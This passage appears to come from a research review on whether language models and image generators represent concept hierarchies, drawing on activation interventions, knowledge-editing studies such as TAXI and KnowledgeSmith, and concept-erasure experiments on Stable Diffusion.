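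With similarity based on human judgements, the best interventions produced the predicted answer in 80–85% of cases across four models. On hard pairs alone (members that are unlike their category and non-members that resemble it), the same interventions had an accuracy of 63–67%, where guessing would give 50%. With similarity based on text, accuracy fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. The part of the activations that controls the inference therefore reflects both category membership and similarity, in proportions that depend on how the analyst measures similarity. The models' own answers also depended on similarity, so some of the drop may reflect their difficulty with these pairs.

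However, the first noun in these questions was always the broader category. Adding reversed questions, such as whether dogs are daxable given that corgis are, could test the asymmetry directly.

Sobotka and colleagues intervened on the training data instead. After teaching a model their invented tree, they regrouped the same names into a conflicting tree and continued training. The model's inferences gradually stopped following the old groups and began to follow the new ones, though less strongly than in a model that had never learned the old tree. In another experiment, models learned only the shared properties and were then given a new property of one entity in the prompt. They extended it to another entity more readily when the two were siblings than when they were more distantly related. But these inferences go from one sibling to another, and the categories have no names that could appear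 in a question, so similar vectors would again be enough to explain the results.

Other studies edit one fact in a model and test whether related answers change too. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) assigned subjects to new categories in Llama-2 7B, for example by making a cobra a kind of dog, and tested properties that should change as a result. The model gave the right new property 43% of the time when some of its weights were rewritten and 47% when the new category was put in the prompt. Guessing would give about 25%, and people who had to imagine the same changes were right 86% of the time. Changing the category therefore changed some of the properties that depend on it, but far from all. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and stronger models may well do better, particularly when the change is in the prompt.

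*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) is a more direct test because it edited or removed facts at the top, middle and bottom of a hierarchy, then measured the effects on related facts. A change at the top should reach everything below it, and a change at the bottom should stay local. Instead, edits tended to spread too far, especially at the lower levels, while removals often failed to spread beyond their target.

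Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six methods for erasing concepts to Stable Diffusion. After a method had erased "vehicle", the model could no longer draw a vehicle on request, but it still drew cars and bicycles. When prompts named a narrower type of vehicle, an image classifier recognised a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the images, compared with 96% before the erasure. For seven of the eleven broad categories, the equivalent figure stayed above 80% with every method. However, erasing a narrow concept damaged similar concepts. Erasing "blue couch", for example, also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

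Changes to the parent don't reach the children, and changes to a child affect its relatives. This looks like the opposite of what a hierarchy predicts, but the failure could lie in the erasure and not in the model's concepts. These methods target a phrase, so they may break the link between the word "vehicle" and the images without changing whatever cars and bicycles have in common. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) notes that current methods still can't make erasing one concept also erase another, but not the reverse.

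A designer can also build the asymmetry into the system. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that makes its decisions through a list of named concepts. When a user switches off a parent such as "animal", the system automatically switches off every concept that its geometry places below that parent. This helps users control the classifier, but the rule guarantees the result, as the gate does in a Tree SAE.

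No published experiment seems to combine all the predictions in the table, but Sakata and colleagues' maps would make a good start. They already change which country the model assigns to a city, so the next step is to check the continent. If the model uses the hierarchy, moving Paris from France to Germany should leave it in Europe, while moving it to Japan should put it in Asia. Similarly, one of their interventions made Llama 3.1 8B favour "soccer player" over "baseball player" for Hank Aaron, and the model should still call him an athlete afterwards. Repeating such tests with random groups of countries or occupations would show whether the result depends on the hierarchy or only on the strength of the intervention.
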